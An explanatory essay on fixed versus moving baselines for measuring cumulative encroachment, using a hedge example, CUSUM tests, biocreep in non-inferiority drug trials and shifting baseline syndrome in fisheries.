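# Fixed and moving baselines for measuring cumulative encroachment

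## What is a baseline, and how does it move?

A baseline is the state that someone compares with the present to measure a loss. Baselines matter whenever people try to protect something over a long period, such as farmland, a fish stock, a legal right or an agent's control over its own affairs. The IPCC (2014), the United Nations' panel on climate science, defines the term more broadly, as the reference state for measuring any change.

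An encroachment is a step that takes away part of something protected. Protected things are often lost through a series of such steps, so a rule against encroachment needs a baseline, the state with which each step is compared. A moving baseline changes as the state changes. If a regulator compares each new step with the state just before it, every step that gets through becomes part of the next starting point. Earlier losses then drop out of the comparison, and a long series of small losses can add up to one that nobody would have accepted all at once. A fixed baseline stays the same no matter how many steps occur. The cumulative loss is the total loss since some starting point, and the figure means little unless that point is specified.

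### The hedge example

Suppose a plot of land is 20 m wide, with a hedge on its east side and a stream on its west. Every year for thirty years, the neighbour moves the hedge 10 cm into the plot. In the fifth year, the stream also washes away 1 m of the west bank, which has nothing to do with the neighbour. After thirty years, the plot is 16 m wide. How much has the owner lost?

The plot is 0.1 m narrower than it was last year, 4 m narrower than it was originally, and 3 m narrower than it would have been without the neighbour. The last two figures differ because the stream would have taken 1 m anyway, leaving the plot 19 m wide.

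These figures don't conflict. The 0.1 m tells the owner how the plot differs from its previous state, the 4 m how it differs from its original state, and the 3 m what difference the neighbour made. Write w(t) for the width at the end of year t, and n(t) for the width the plot would have had if the neighbour had left the hedge alone from the start. Then the loss in year t is:

- against the previous year, w(t−1) − w(t)
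- against the original plot, w(0) − w(t)
- against the no-action case, n(t) − w(t)

| End of year | Actual width (m) | Width without the neighbour (m) | Loss against previous year (m) | Loss against original plot (m) | Loss against no-action case (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
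| 6 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

For the first four years, the original plot and the no-action case give the same result because only the neighbour is changing the plot. The stream then creates a permanent one-metre difference between the two baselines.

The yearly losses also add up to the total: twenty-nine years at 0.1 m and one at 1.1 m make 4 m. So measuring against the previous year doesn't destroy any information, provided someone keeps all thirty results and sums them. The trouble starts when each comparison begins afresh and nobody keeps the old ones. (People's memories may do the same thing without any rule, a tendency that ecologists call shifting baseline syndrome.)

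The no-action case is slightly awkward to classify. It changes over time, from 20 m to 19 m when the stream floods, but nothing the neighbour does to the hedge can change it. That holds only if the imagined inaction begins in year one. If the neighbour is instead imagined to skip only this year's move, the baseline is 16.1 m and the loss is 0.1 m, which again leaves out the first twenty-nine moves. Anyone who uses a no-action case therefore has to say when the inaction begins. AI researchers call the first version the initial inaction baseline and the second the stepwise inaction baseline.

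Fields use the word "baseline" differently. In *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions*, Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) reserve it for a known state at a fixed point in history and call the no-action case a "counterfactual". Climate researchers also use the term "counterfactual baseline". Counting both the historical state and the no-action case as baselines makes it easier to compare ecology, law and AI.

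### Step limits, caps and floors

A step limit is a rule that allows any single step below a given size. Say the village forbids anyone to move a hedge by more than 15 cm in a year, and the neighbour moves it 10 cm each year. Every move is within the limit, so the rule never stops the neighbour, no matter how many years the moves continue.

If the village applies the same 15 cm limit to the plot's width, whatever the cause of the change, the owner gets only one alarm. It comes in year five, when the plot shrinks by 1.1 m, 1 m of which is due to the stream. In year six the comparison starts from 18.5 m, the yearly loss is back to 0.1 m, and the plot passes again.

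A cap on the total loss also needs a baseline. If the village measures a 1 m cap from the original plot, the loss exceeds the cap in year five, when the neighbour has taken only half a metre. If it measures the same cap against the no-action case, the neighbour reaches the cap in year ten and exceeds it in year eleven.

A floor, unlike a baseline, is a minimum condition that must hold whatever the past was. If the village says that no plot may be narrower than 12 m, it can check compliance with a tape measure, without any records. But this check doesn't distinguish the owner's plot from one that has always been 16 m wide, because both pass with 4 m to spare.

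*Baseline matters*, by Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, compares ways of defining a marine heatwave, a prolonged period of unusually high ocean temperature. Most definitions judge what is unusually high against past temperatures at the same place. A researcher can also use the highest temperature that a particular organism tolerates. Much like a floor, this upper limit does not depend on which past years the researcher picks, though it may shift over generations if the organism adapts.

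### How a baseline moves

Comparing the plot with last year's width is the extreme case, because the baseline moves every year. Baselines that move more slowly give answers in between. If the plot is surveyed every ten years and the owner compares each year with the last survey before it, the loss in year thirty is 1 m, because the plot was 17 m wide in year twenty. If the owner compares the plot with its average width over the preceding thirty years, the loss is about 1.7 m.

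Weather services use this kind of schedule. A climate "normal" is a thirty-year average, which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used to renew every thirty years. WMO (2021) reports that normals are now renewed every ten years, so that 1991–2020 follows 1981–2010, because the older method was unlikely to guide most users well in a changing climate. Alongside this moving baseline, WMO retains a fixed one, 1961–1990, as its standard reference period for assessing long-term climate change.

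The schedule for updating the baseline can greatly change the result. With a fixed baseline such as 1982–2011, Smith and colleagues explain, heatwaves become longer and more frequent as the sea warms, and with a few degrees of warming they can merge into a permanent heatwave, which they call saturation. With a baseline that always covers the preceding thirty years, the threshold rises along with the sea. If temperatures vary around their average as much as before, the heatwaves then hardly change, even though the water is much warmer. Because satellite records begin in 1982, a thirty-year moving baseline also can't be used to identify heatwaves before 2012.

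Researchers can also subtract the long-term trend from the data before they look for unusual events. This is a sensible way to study what triggers a particular hot spell. Applied to the hedge, it would remove the neighbour's steady 10 cm a year and leave only the stream's metre in year five.

### Which comparison suits which purpose

**Detecting a change.** Comparing each year with the previous one makes year five stand out immediately, at 1.1 m against the usual 0.1 m. Comparing with the original plot is worse at this. An alarm set at 1 m would sound in year five and every year after. This is another case of saturation, because the owner couldn't tell from the alarm whether anything new had happened.

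Comparing something only with its previous state can miss slow changes. The IPCC's *Annex VII* (2021), a glossary, defines detection as demonstrating that a system has changed in some defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change, and requires that the change be unlikely to arise from chance variation alone. If trimming and growth shift a hedge's edge by 10 or 20 cm from one year to the next, nobody can detect an encroachment of 10 cm a year by comparing two neighbouring years. Over thirty years, the same encroachment adds up to 3 m and is obvious. The previous state is therefore a good baseline for catching sudden changes, but a gradual change may need an older baseline before anyone can establish that it is there.

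**Measuring the total loss.** Total loss has to be measured from a stated original state, and the answer depends on the date chosen for that state. Bull and colleagues give the example of the Aral Sea, where 74% of the area has turned from saline lake into semiarid scrubland over recent decades. A conservation plan that starts from 1960 would have a very different target from one that starts from 2000. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty, governments agreed on 1990 as the baseline for measuring their emissions cuts.

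A recent starting date can be used without hiding earlier losses. The IPCC distinguishes a total carbon budget, the carbon dioxide that humanity can emit from pre-industrial times onward while keeping warming to a given level, from a remaining carbon budget, which is counted from a recent date. Similarly, suppose the owner had been willing to lose 5 m in all. Counted from year thirty, the remaining allowance is 1 m, because the 4 m already lost has been subtracted. The earlier losses would be hidden only if the allowance were reset to 5 m when the starting date moved.

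Assigning responsibility to a neighbour requires a baseline of what would have happened if the neighbour had not acted. Climate science makes a similar comparison. ISIpedia's *IPCC definitions* reproduces the IPCC's definition of an observed impact as the difference between the observed state of a system and a counterfactual baseline.

Nobody ever sees the 19 m plot. *Money for Nothing?*, which calls for better evaluation of conservation spending, describes the same problem in conservation projects, where staff record what they can observe and leave out what would have happened without the project. *Streamlining counterfactual ecosystem restoration and conservation impact evaluation in R* describes a common remedy, which is to measure both the affected site and a similar unaffected site before and after. The owner could do this with the next plot along the stream, which has no encroaching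 neighbour. If that plot lost 1 m over the thirty years while the owner's lost 4 m, the estimate of the neighbour's share is 3 m. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the plots match. If the other plot lies on a bend where the stream cut away 2 m, the estimate of the neighbour's share would be 2 m instead of 3 m.

The choice of baseline can also reverse a conclusion. Bull and colleagues modelled biodiversity offsets, which require developers who destroy habitat to create or protect habitat elsewhere so that there is no net loss. They ran a general model over 100 years for regions where nature was declining, stable or recovering, and then a more realistic simulation of native grassland near Melbourne. Offsets were less likely to achieve no net loss in declining regions than in stable or recovering ones when measured against a fixed past state, but could achieve it only in declining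 regions when measured against a future with no development. This happens in the general model because it assumes that managed offset land keeps its value while untouched land decays. Developing and offsetting can therefore leave a declining region better off than no development would, although the region still ends up poorer than it began.

Lawyers and philosophers draw a similar distinction. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, distinguishes being worse off than before an act from being worse off than one would have been without it. He argues that an act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they were before, but that courts should often set compensation by what would have happened otherwise. Lord Blackburn stated the usual rule in an 1880 House of Lords case, that damages should be the sum that puts the injured person where they would have been without the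 wrong.

For the hedge as described, both tests put the neighbour's share at 3 m. They give different answers when something else would have caused the same loss. Suppose a landslip would have carried off the same 3 m strip if the neighbour had never touched it. Measured against the no-action case, the neighbour's share is now zero, even though the neighbour moved the hedge. Perry discusses a similar real case, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The court held that the railway company responsible for one fire would owe nothing if the other had a natural origin, but would owe the full amount if another wrongdoer had set it. The court's decision about what to include in the no-action case was partly a judgment about fairness. Perry thinks the usual rule is roughly right, but he calls it a contestable moral judgment and says he would like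 a better justification for it.

The underlying dispute about harm is still open. Zhou, in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a historical baseline, on which an event harms someone if it causes them to be worse off than before. Alastair Norcross argues that we can't simply say an act harms someone and can only compare it with named alternatives. On his view, it is incomplete to say that the neighbour harmed the owner, and one would have to say that the owner has 3 m less than if the neighbour had left the hedge where it was. Eggleston disputes Norcross's position in *Some Acts Really Harm*.

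## How much can be lost when every step is small?

If each step is limited to e, the loss after n steps can be up to n × e. Under the village's limit of 15 cm a year, a neighbour who moves the hedge by just under 15 cm every year takes almost 4.5 m in thirty years, and the whole 20 m plot is gone in year 134. If the village had written "15 cm at a time" instead of "15 cm a year", the neighbour could take the plot in a week, because the rule would not limit how often the hedge could be moved.

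Many limits are proportional. If each step takes a share p of whatever is left, the fraction remaining after n steps is (1 − p)^n. A 2% loss repeated fifty times leaves 0.98^50, or about 36%, and more than half is gone by the thirty-fifth step. Halving the loss per step makes little difference if the number of steps doubles, since a 1% loss repeated a hundred times leaves about 37%.

The total loss depends on what the 2% is a percentage of. If each step could take 2% of the original amount, fifty steps would leave nothing. If the limit is 2% of the current amount, the permitted step shrinks as the protected thing shrinks. A moving baseline is therefore stricter in this one respect, though it still allows nearly two-thirds to be lost over fifty steps.

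### Keeping a running total

Someone who can measure only the individual steps can still put a ceiling on the total. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that going straight from one place to another is never longer than going by way of a third. Write d for distance and s₀, s₁, …, sₙ for the successive states. Applying the rule repeatedly gives:

d(s₀, sₙ) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ)

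The lengths of the steps add up to the hedge's net movement if it always moves the same way, and to more than that if the neighbour reverses some of the moves. If the neighbour moves the hedge 10 cm into the plot every year for twenty years and then 10 cm back every year for ten, the steps add up to 3 m but the owner has lost only 1 m.

Adding up step sizes can therefore overstate how far the present is from the start, but can't understate it. A bare step limit fails because nobody keeps this sum. (Penalties summed over an AI agent's steps and privacy budgets, which limit what a database discloses in total, are running totals of this sort.)

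Because of this overstatement, if the village capped the sum of all hedge movements at 2.5 m, it would stop the neighbour halfway through giving the land back. To measure lost land, the village could instead count inward moves as positive and outward moves as negative, which gives the true net loss of 1 m. If it cares about birds that nest in the hedge, it might prefer to count every move, because moving the hedge back doesn't restore the nests.

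### The cumulative sum test

Real measurements go up and down by chance, and a plain running total collects the noise along with the losses. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that deals with most of this problem, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the loss at step t, m is the target (the loss per step that counts as normal), and k is a small allowance for chance. The sum S starts at zero, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, a run of good years doesn't build up credit that delays a later alarm.

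Suppose each step takes 0.3 units, with m = 0, k = 0.1 and h = 2. Every step adds 0.2 to the sum, which reaches exactly 2.0 at step 10 and 2.2 at step 11, when the alarm sounds. A step limit of 0.5 would never trip in this example or in any row below, however many steps were taken.

| Loss per step | CUSUM alarm | Total lost by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | step 7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | step 11 | 3.3 |
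| 0.2 | step 21 | 4.2 |
| 0.15 | step 41 | 6.15 |
| 0.1 | never | no limit |

Slower encroachment causes more total loss before the alarm sounds, and encroachment of no more than m + k per step can continue indefinitely without triggering it. Lowering k reduces how much can be taken per step undetected, but causes more false alarms. A cap on the total loss prevents indefinite encroachment where someone knows the original state and can measure the present one accurately.

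CUSUM also depends on the target m staying fixed. Suppose an analyst resets m after every five steps to the average loss over those five. The sum rises to 1.0 over the first five steps, as before. The analyst then sets m to 0.3, so each further loss of 0.3 changes the sum by 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1, or −0.1. The sum is back at zero by step 15, and the alarm never sounds. If the analyst had reset m only every twenty steps, the alarm would have sounded at step 11, before the first reset.

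Someone who knows the schedule can do even better. If the loss per step is 0.1 for five steps, then 0.2 for five, then 0.3, then 0.4, the sum stays at zero because each increase only equals the allowance k. After twenty steps, 5 units are gone, and losses of 0.4 can continue indefinitely without triggering either CUSUM or the step limit of 0.5. A running total gives no protection if the baseline for a normal loss keeps moving towards the actual losses.

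### Non-inferiority trials and biocreep

Drug regulation has a well-studied version of the same problem. Researchers usually test a new drug against a placebo, a dummy treatment. If an existing drug prevents death or irreversible harm, giving some patients a placebo instead would generally be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one, called the active control. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug only has to be not much worse than the control, which may be a reasonable trade if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

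The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how to define "not much worse" in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). Researchers choose a margin M in advance, and the new drug passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T, the control's effect minus the new drug's effect, is below M. The largest margin that makes sense, M1, is the control's whole effect over placebo, as estimated from past trials. A drug that passes with this margin has some effect, but perhaps very little, so researchers usually choose a smaller margin, M2, to preserve part of the control's benefit. In one of the FDA's illustrations, the new drug passes even though the entire confidence interval favours the control, which shows that the new drug is worse.

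A lung cancer trial comparing a new drug, pemetrexed, with docetaxel shows how much depends on the choice of margin. In an earlier trial, the rate of the event being counted was 1.78 times as high on placebo as on docetaxel (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.86). Taken at face value, this ratio would allow pemetrexed an event rate up to 78% higher than docetaxel's before it lost all advantage over placebo. Using the cautious end of the interval, 1.14, cuts this to 14%. Also requiring pemetrexed to keep half of docetaxel's effect cuts it to about 7%.

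Biocreep may occur when each newly approved drug becomes the control for the next. The US Government Accountability Office's report *New Drug Approval* (2010) describes it as a concern that successive generations of drugs could become less and less effective until regulators approve drugs no better than placebo.

With a fixed margin, the worst case is n × e again. Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* with four successive drugs, each ten percentage points less effective than the one before, so that the fourth is 40 points worse than the original treatment. If each drug must instead keep half of its predecessor's effect, the fourth could have as little as a sixteenth of the original effect. With a proportional margin, the benefit never reaches zero, but it can still become too small to matter to patients.

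### Why the worst case is unlikely

A drug that is truly worse by the full margin passes about 2.5% of the time, because a 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of error on the relevant side. If the trials are independent, four such drugs in a row would pass about once in 2.6 million attempts.

Drugs that are only slightly worse pass much more often, though. On the usual normal approximation, a trial large enough to pass an equally good drug 90% of the time will pass a drug that is worse by half the margin about 37% of the time, and one that is worse by a quarter of the margin about 68% of the time. The chance of losing one whole margin is therefore 2.5% in one step, about 13% in two steps and about 22% in four. These figures assume that companies develop such drugs and that each one becomes the next control. If biocreep happens, it is more likely to come from many slightly worse drugs than from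 a few much worse ones.

The 2.5% figure also applies only if patients take the drug they were assigned. If 30% of the patients in each group switch to the other drug, and researchers still count them in their original groups, a true difference of ten points appears as four. Mo and colleagues report that if even 10% of patients switch, the chance of passing a drug that is worse by the full margin can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. With 30% switching throughout their four-drug example, the fourth drug has a 7% chance of becoming the standard treatment.

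### Simulations of biocreep

How often ineffective drugs get through also depends on which drugs companies bring to trial. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated series of eleven trials, with 500 patients per group. The first trial compared placebo with a drug whose true hazard ratio was 1.5, meaning that patients on placebo suffered the event at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Each of the other ten trials compared a new drug with an already approved one, usually the one with the highest estimated effect.

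Everson-Stewart and Emerson drew the new drugs' true effects at random from one of nine distributions, each with an average equal to or lower than the first drug's effect. A new drug passed if the evidence showed that it kept at least half of the control's effect. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug (a hazard ratio of 1.10 or less) or a harmful one (below 1) was approved.

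In the setting that they describe most fully, the new drugs had an average hazard ratio of 1.36, and each trial stopped after 100 events. Ineffective drugs won approval in 0.6% of runs and harmful drugs in none. About 95% of the approved drugs kept at least half of the first drug's effect, and the approved drugs didn't get steadily worse over the series. The worst results, across the different distributions and trial sizes, were higher:

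| Conditions | Highest share of runs approving an ineffective drug | Highest share of runs approving a harmful drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| It falls steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the control | 48% | 36% |

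The rates in the first row are low partly because the simulated rule kept a running total. No later trial included a placebo, so the analysis estimated each new drug's effect over placebo by adding its effect over the control, from the current trial, to the control's effect over placebo, from the earlier ones. Both effects were expressed as logarithms of hazard ratios. Their uncertainties add up too, so the estimate for a control far down the chain is less certain, and the next drug needs better results to pass. The last row of the table shows the results when the analysis leaves out that uncertainty.

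Adding the two numbers gives the right answer only if the control works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. It could fail if, for example, patients who respond well to existing drugs stop volunteering for trials. The control then works less well in the patients who remain, but the sum still includes the old, higher estimate. Bigger trials only partly solve this problem. When the share of patients who could benefit fell steadily, even trials that ran to 500 events led to the approval of an ineffective drug in up to 10.2% of runs.

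An error in the first trial also affects every later comparison. Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that in the runs that went wrong, the first drug's estimated effect tended to be especially high. In the setting they examined, the first ineffective approval typically came late, around the ninth trial.

The low rates also depend on the assumption, made in most of the simulations, that new drugs came from a fixed pool, so a worse standard treatment didn't lead to worse candidates. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried a pool whose average was always slightly below the current standard. When drugs varied little and the share of responsive patients was falling, ineffective drugs won approval in 23% of runs, compared with none when the pool was fixed.

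Which pool is more realistic probably depends on the treatment. A search for new molecules can find something better than the current standard. But doctors who want to know how short a course of treatment can be may test a shorter course against the shortest one accepted so far, so every candidate is a further reduction. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes this form of biocreep and avoids it by testing all durations in a single trial.

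### Evidence from real trials

There isn't much sign of biocreep in real drug approvals. Of the 175 applications for new kinds of drug that GAO examined from fiscal years 2002 to 2009, 43 included evidence from non-inferiority trials. FDA approved 18 based on that evidence, with margins of 5% to 20%. GAO found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* adds that GAO judged the new drugs more effective than placebo. These findings are reassuring about those 18 drugs, but eight years is a short time to look for a decline over several generations.

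In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) checked whether new treatments in such trials tend to be worse than their controls. They found results for 63 registered trials. To their surprise, the average effect slightly favoured the new treatments, and they concluded that biocreep was not imminent, at least on average.

In a later study from the same group, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) collected the margins from 174 trials and calculated, for each, the probability that a treatment that passes is worse than its control. The median was 56%. This is mostly a finding about the margins, because the calculation assumes that 69% of the treatments entering trials are worse than their controls. If only half are worse, the average probability falls to 36%. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge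 that the milder assumption may be more realistic, since two reviews of actual results, one of them their own, put the average difference near zero.

An average near zero across medicine could still hide a decline in one field. In the same study, the median probability ranged from 40% in oncology to 63% in psychiatry and diabetes. Medical devices may deserve more attention than drugs. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, reports that trials of coronary stents and heart valves use wide margins, often with no clear advantage to justify any loss of efficacy. It warns of biocreep if researchers test each generation of devices only against the one before.

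### Choosing the comparator

Regulators protect against this mainly by requiring good evidence about the control. Since 1985, FDA's regulations have required researchers to explain why the drugs in such a trial should count as effective, for instance by citing earlier placebo-controlled studies of the control. FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Non-inferiority Trial Guidelines, Withdraws Antimicrobial Recommendations* (2016) summarised FDA's final guidance as advising a control with a well-defined effect. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, asks for a control with a substantial, precisely estimated effect, ideally from several well-controlled trials.

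A drug approved only because it was not much worse than another has no placebo trials of its own, so these requirements favour using an older drug that has them as the control. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the control's own placebo-controlled trials, rather than on an estimate from an earlier comparison between two drugs. This ties each new drug to a fixed baseline, placebo, even if the control changes.

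Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that always choosing the best approved drug as the control made little difference compared with choosing whichever control would make it easiest for a useless drug to pass. In the worst setting, both strategies let ineffective drugs through in 6.0% of runs. That comparison assumed constancy, though, which researchers can't easily check without a placebo group. *Through the looking glass* reports that the European Medicines Agency has suggested including a placebo group wherever possible, but in many of these trials it would be unethical. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) explains that researchers traditionally have to rely on historical estimates and assume that they apply to today's patients.

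A fixed baseline also does not protect improvements made after it was set. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this with diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. Each version was scored on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other.

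Suppose a version of the software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The first update lowers sensitivity to 87.5% and raises specificity to 91.25%. The second raises sensitivity to 88.75% and lowers specificity to 88.75%. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates the software is worse on both measures than when it started. When Feng and colleagues simulated a long series of such updates, comparing each one with the last approved version consistently produced this gradual decline, called biocreep.

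They next simulated updates that improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between getting worse for ten rounds and getting better for ten. Comparing with the original version gave the worst results, about as bad as approving everything. Once the software was much better than the original, it could lose most of that improvement and still pass. Comparing with the last approved version did best here, although the same policy had failed when the updates steadily got worse.

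Feng and colleagues propose requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. This rule prevented biocreep in the first simulation and mostly preserved the improvements in the second. The stricter tests make it somewhat harder for good updates to pass. The method also relies on the versions' relative performance staying fairly stable. If changes in the patients keep altering which version is better, it is hard even to say which approvals were mistakes.

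## Do people lose sight of the original state?

Measuring a cumulative loss requires knowing the original state. Drug trials leave written records, but people were using most fish stocks, woods and rivers long before anyone counted anything in them. People then judge the present by what they remember or what their elders told them. Shifting baseline syndrome is the tendency to treat the conditions one first knew, or now knows, as normal, and so to forget earlier losses.

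Losing sight of the original state can turn a fixed baseline into a moving one without anybody changing a rule. The 20 m plot loses 10 cm a year to the neighbour and lost a further 1 m to the stream in year five. Suppose the owner hands it to a daughter in year ten, when it is 18 m wide, and she hands it to her son in year twenty, when it is 17 m wide. If each heir treats the width at the handover as normal, then in year thirty, when the plot is 16 m wide, the son thinks the family has lost 1 m. His mother would say 2 m, and the original owner 4 m, of which the neighbour took 3 m and the stream 1 m.

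### Pauly's essay of 1995

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”* (2017), he recalls writing it quickly because a journal editor had a page to fill after another author failed to deliver.

Pauly was writing about fisheries scientists more than about fishers or the public. He argued that each generation of scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the baseline and measures later changes against it. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have fallen further, and those smaller stocks become the new baseline. The profession gradually gets used to species disappearing and ends up with the wrong reference points for judging the damage from overfishing or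 setting recovery targets.

The essay's evidence for this was thin. Pauly described a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. He also cited the writer Farley Mowat's estimate that fish and other exploited sea life off Atlantic Canada had fallen to less than a tenth of their level two centuries earlier. Both examples suggest that sea life had declined greatly, but neither shows what scientists believed, and Pauly didn't survey any scientists.

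He told Oceana that astronomers use eclipses recorded in ancient Sumerian or Chinese documents as data, while fisheries scientists dismiss an old report of a bigger fish as an anecdote.

Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, count 1,560 citations of the essay by March 2023. They also found a forerunner from 1903, when H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, reported how fishers answered when asked whether the supply of Murray cod, a large river fish, was the same as before or falling off. Their answers changed remarkably evenly with age, which Dannevig took as evidence that the cod were declining. Later researchers have used the same kind of pattern to argue that the young don't know what has been lost, a different claim that needs more support.

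### Two kinds of forgetting

Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, set out what that support should be. They distinguish two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, older people don't pass on what they know, so younger people never learn about past conditions. In personal amnesia, people forget what they themselves saw. The grandson has generational amnesia if he believes the plot was always 17 m wide, as it was when he took it over in year twenty. The original owner has personal amnesia if they believe in year thirty, when the plot is 16 m wide, that it was always that width.

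If the grandparent, who was the original owner, still remembers the original state, the grandson only needs to ask. Otherwise, the family needs an old map or photograph.

Papworth and colleagues say that two conditions must hold before anyone can claim to have found the syndrome. The environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If both hold, differences between younger and older people may indicate generational amnesia. People may have personal amnesia if they wrongly believe that past conditions were the same as today's.

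Without these conditions, an age difference is hard to interpret. If old people say that fish were once plentiful and young people disagree, the young may be ignorant of the past, or the old may be wrong. The clearest case in the paper was a village in Yorkshire, England, where the researchers could compare residents' beliefs about past and present birds with survey data. They found evidence of both kinds of amnesia. Few places have such long records, and people depend most on memory in the places that lack them.

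### Three generations of fishers

The best-known study of the syndrome comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over sixty years. Researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations, asking which species and fishing sites had become depleted and how many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, each person had caught on their best day.

Old fishers named five times as many depleted species as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted sites. The old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many grouper on their best days. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common or that waters near the shore had been productive, although people who remembered this were still alive. The researchers also found no sign that losses had slowed for the younger generations.

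The catches are evidence about the fish, and the lists of species and sites are evidence about what people know. An obvious weakness of the catch comparison is that someone who has fished for forty years has had many more chances of a lucky day than someone who has fished for five. This probably doesn't matter much. Suppose the sea had not changed, both people fished 200 days a year, and daily catches followed an exponential distribution, in which very large catches are rare. The older fisher's best catch in 8,000 days would then be, on average, about 1.3 times the younger fisher's best in 1,000. That is far below 25, although 25 is the largest difference and not a typical one.

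*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports a similar gap in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil. Among older fishers who used beach seines (long nets hauled in from the shore), 73% recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare there. The syndrome is most harmful in cases like this, because people who believe a shark was always rare have little reason to want its numbers to recover.

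Not every community loses track of decline, though. *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?* reports interviews on Sainte-Marie, an island off Madagascar, where 93% of the men and all the women who fished said that fish had become less abundant. More than half of the men gave local names of species that had disappeared, 31 names in all. These answers don't show whether people knew how much had gone, because someone who remembered a 10% decline would count as having noticed, as would someone who remembered a 90% decline.

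### Checking memories against records

Older people may exaggerate how good things used to be, because a wonderful day's fishing is easier to remember than an ordinary one. Fishers who did badly may also have left the trade decades ago, so interviewers meet only the ones who did well.

Where written records exist, researchers can check people's memories against them. *Telling the same story* compared fishers' accounts with landing data, the records of fish brought ashore, in a village on Brazil's south-eastern coast. In this case the two sources agreed that large, valuable fish had declined and that fishers had turned to more abundant but cheaper species. A standard indicator, the average position of the catch in the food chain, showed no decline, so an official who watched only that number would have missed the change that the fishers described.

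Photographs are another check that can go back further than official statistics. Charter boat passengers in Key West, Florida, posed on the dock with their catch. Half a century ago, the fish on display included sharks with an average length of just under 2 m. In 2007, the catch was mostly small snappers averaging about 34 cm. Photographs from 1956 to 1985 show that the average number of goliath grouper displayed per trip had fallen 86% by 1979, well before the fishery closed in 1990. Someone who started counting in 1990 could see a recovery even if numbers were still far below those in the early photographs.

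Pictures like these are also biased, because people photograph their best fish. This bias does not distort the measured trend if people chose which fish to display in the same way throughout. It would distort the trend if, for example, later visitors released large fish at sea instead of bringing them back to the dock.

For earlier periods, researchers have to use written accounts. Sáenz-Arroyo (2006) reviewed reports by early travellers to the Gulf of California, whose pearl oyster fishery collapsed after two thousand years. The review suggests that managers should be required to study such reports before deciding how to manage marine ecosystems today. Memories are still useful. In *Six decades of fishery change inferred from fishers’ recollections*, Jones, Costa and colleagues work from people's best catches, which researchers also asked about in the Gulf.

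Official records can mislead even when nobody has forgotten anything. Pauly told Oceana that the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, which compiles figures on the world's fish catch, corrects for missing data in the present but not in the past. He calls this "presentist bias". Suppose the true catch fell from 100 tonnes to 80, but the old records captured only 70 of the original 100. If statisticians fill in the gaps for the present year only, the records show a rise of 14%, from 70 tonnes to 80, instead of a fall of 20%. A fixed baseline gives the wrong answer here because its recorded value is too low.

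### Other reasons why young and old disagree

Age differences can also arise without a failure of memory or communication. At Arraial do Cabo, as the old targets ran out, fishers had switched to species they once ignored or used as bait. Older fishers mentioned certain snappers and groupers as depleted, but young spearfishers did not. Perhaps nobody told them, but they may also have had little reason to learn about fish they don't hunt.

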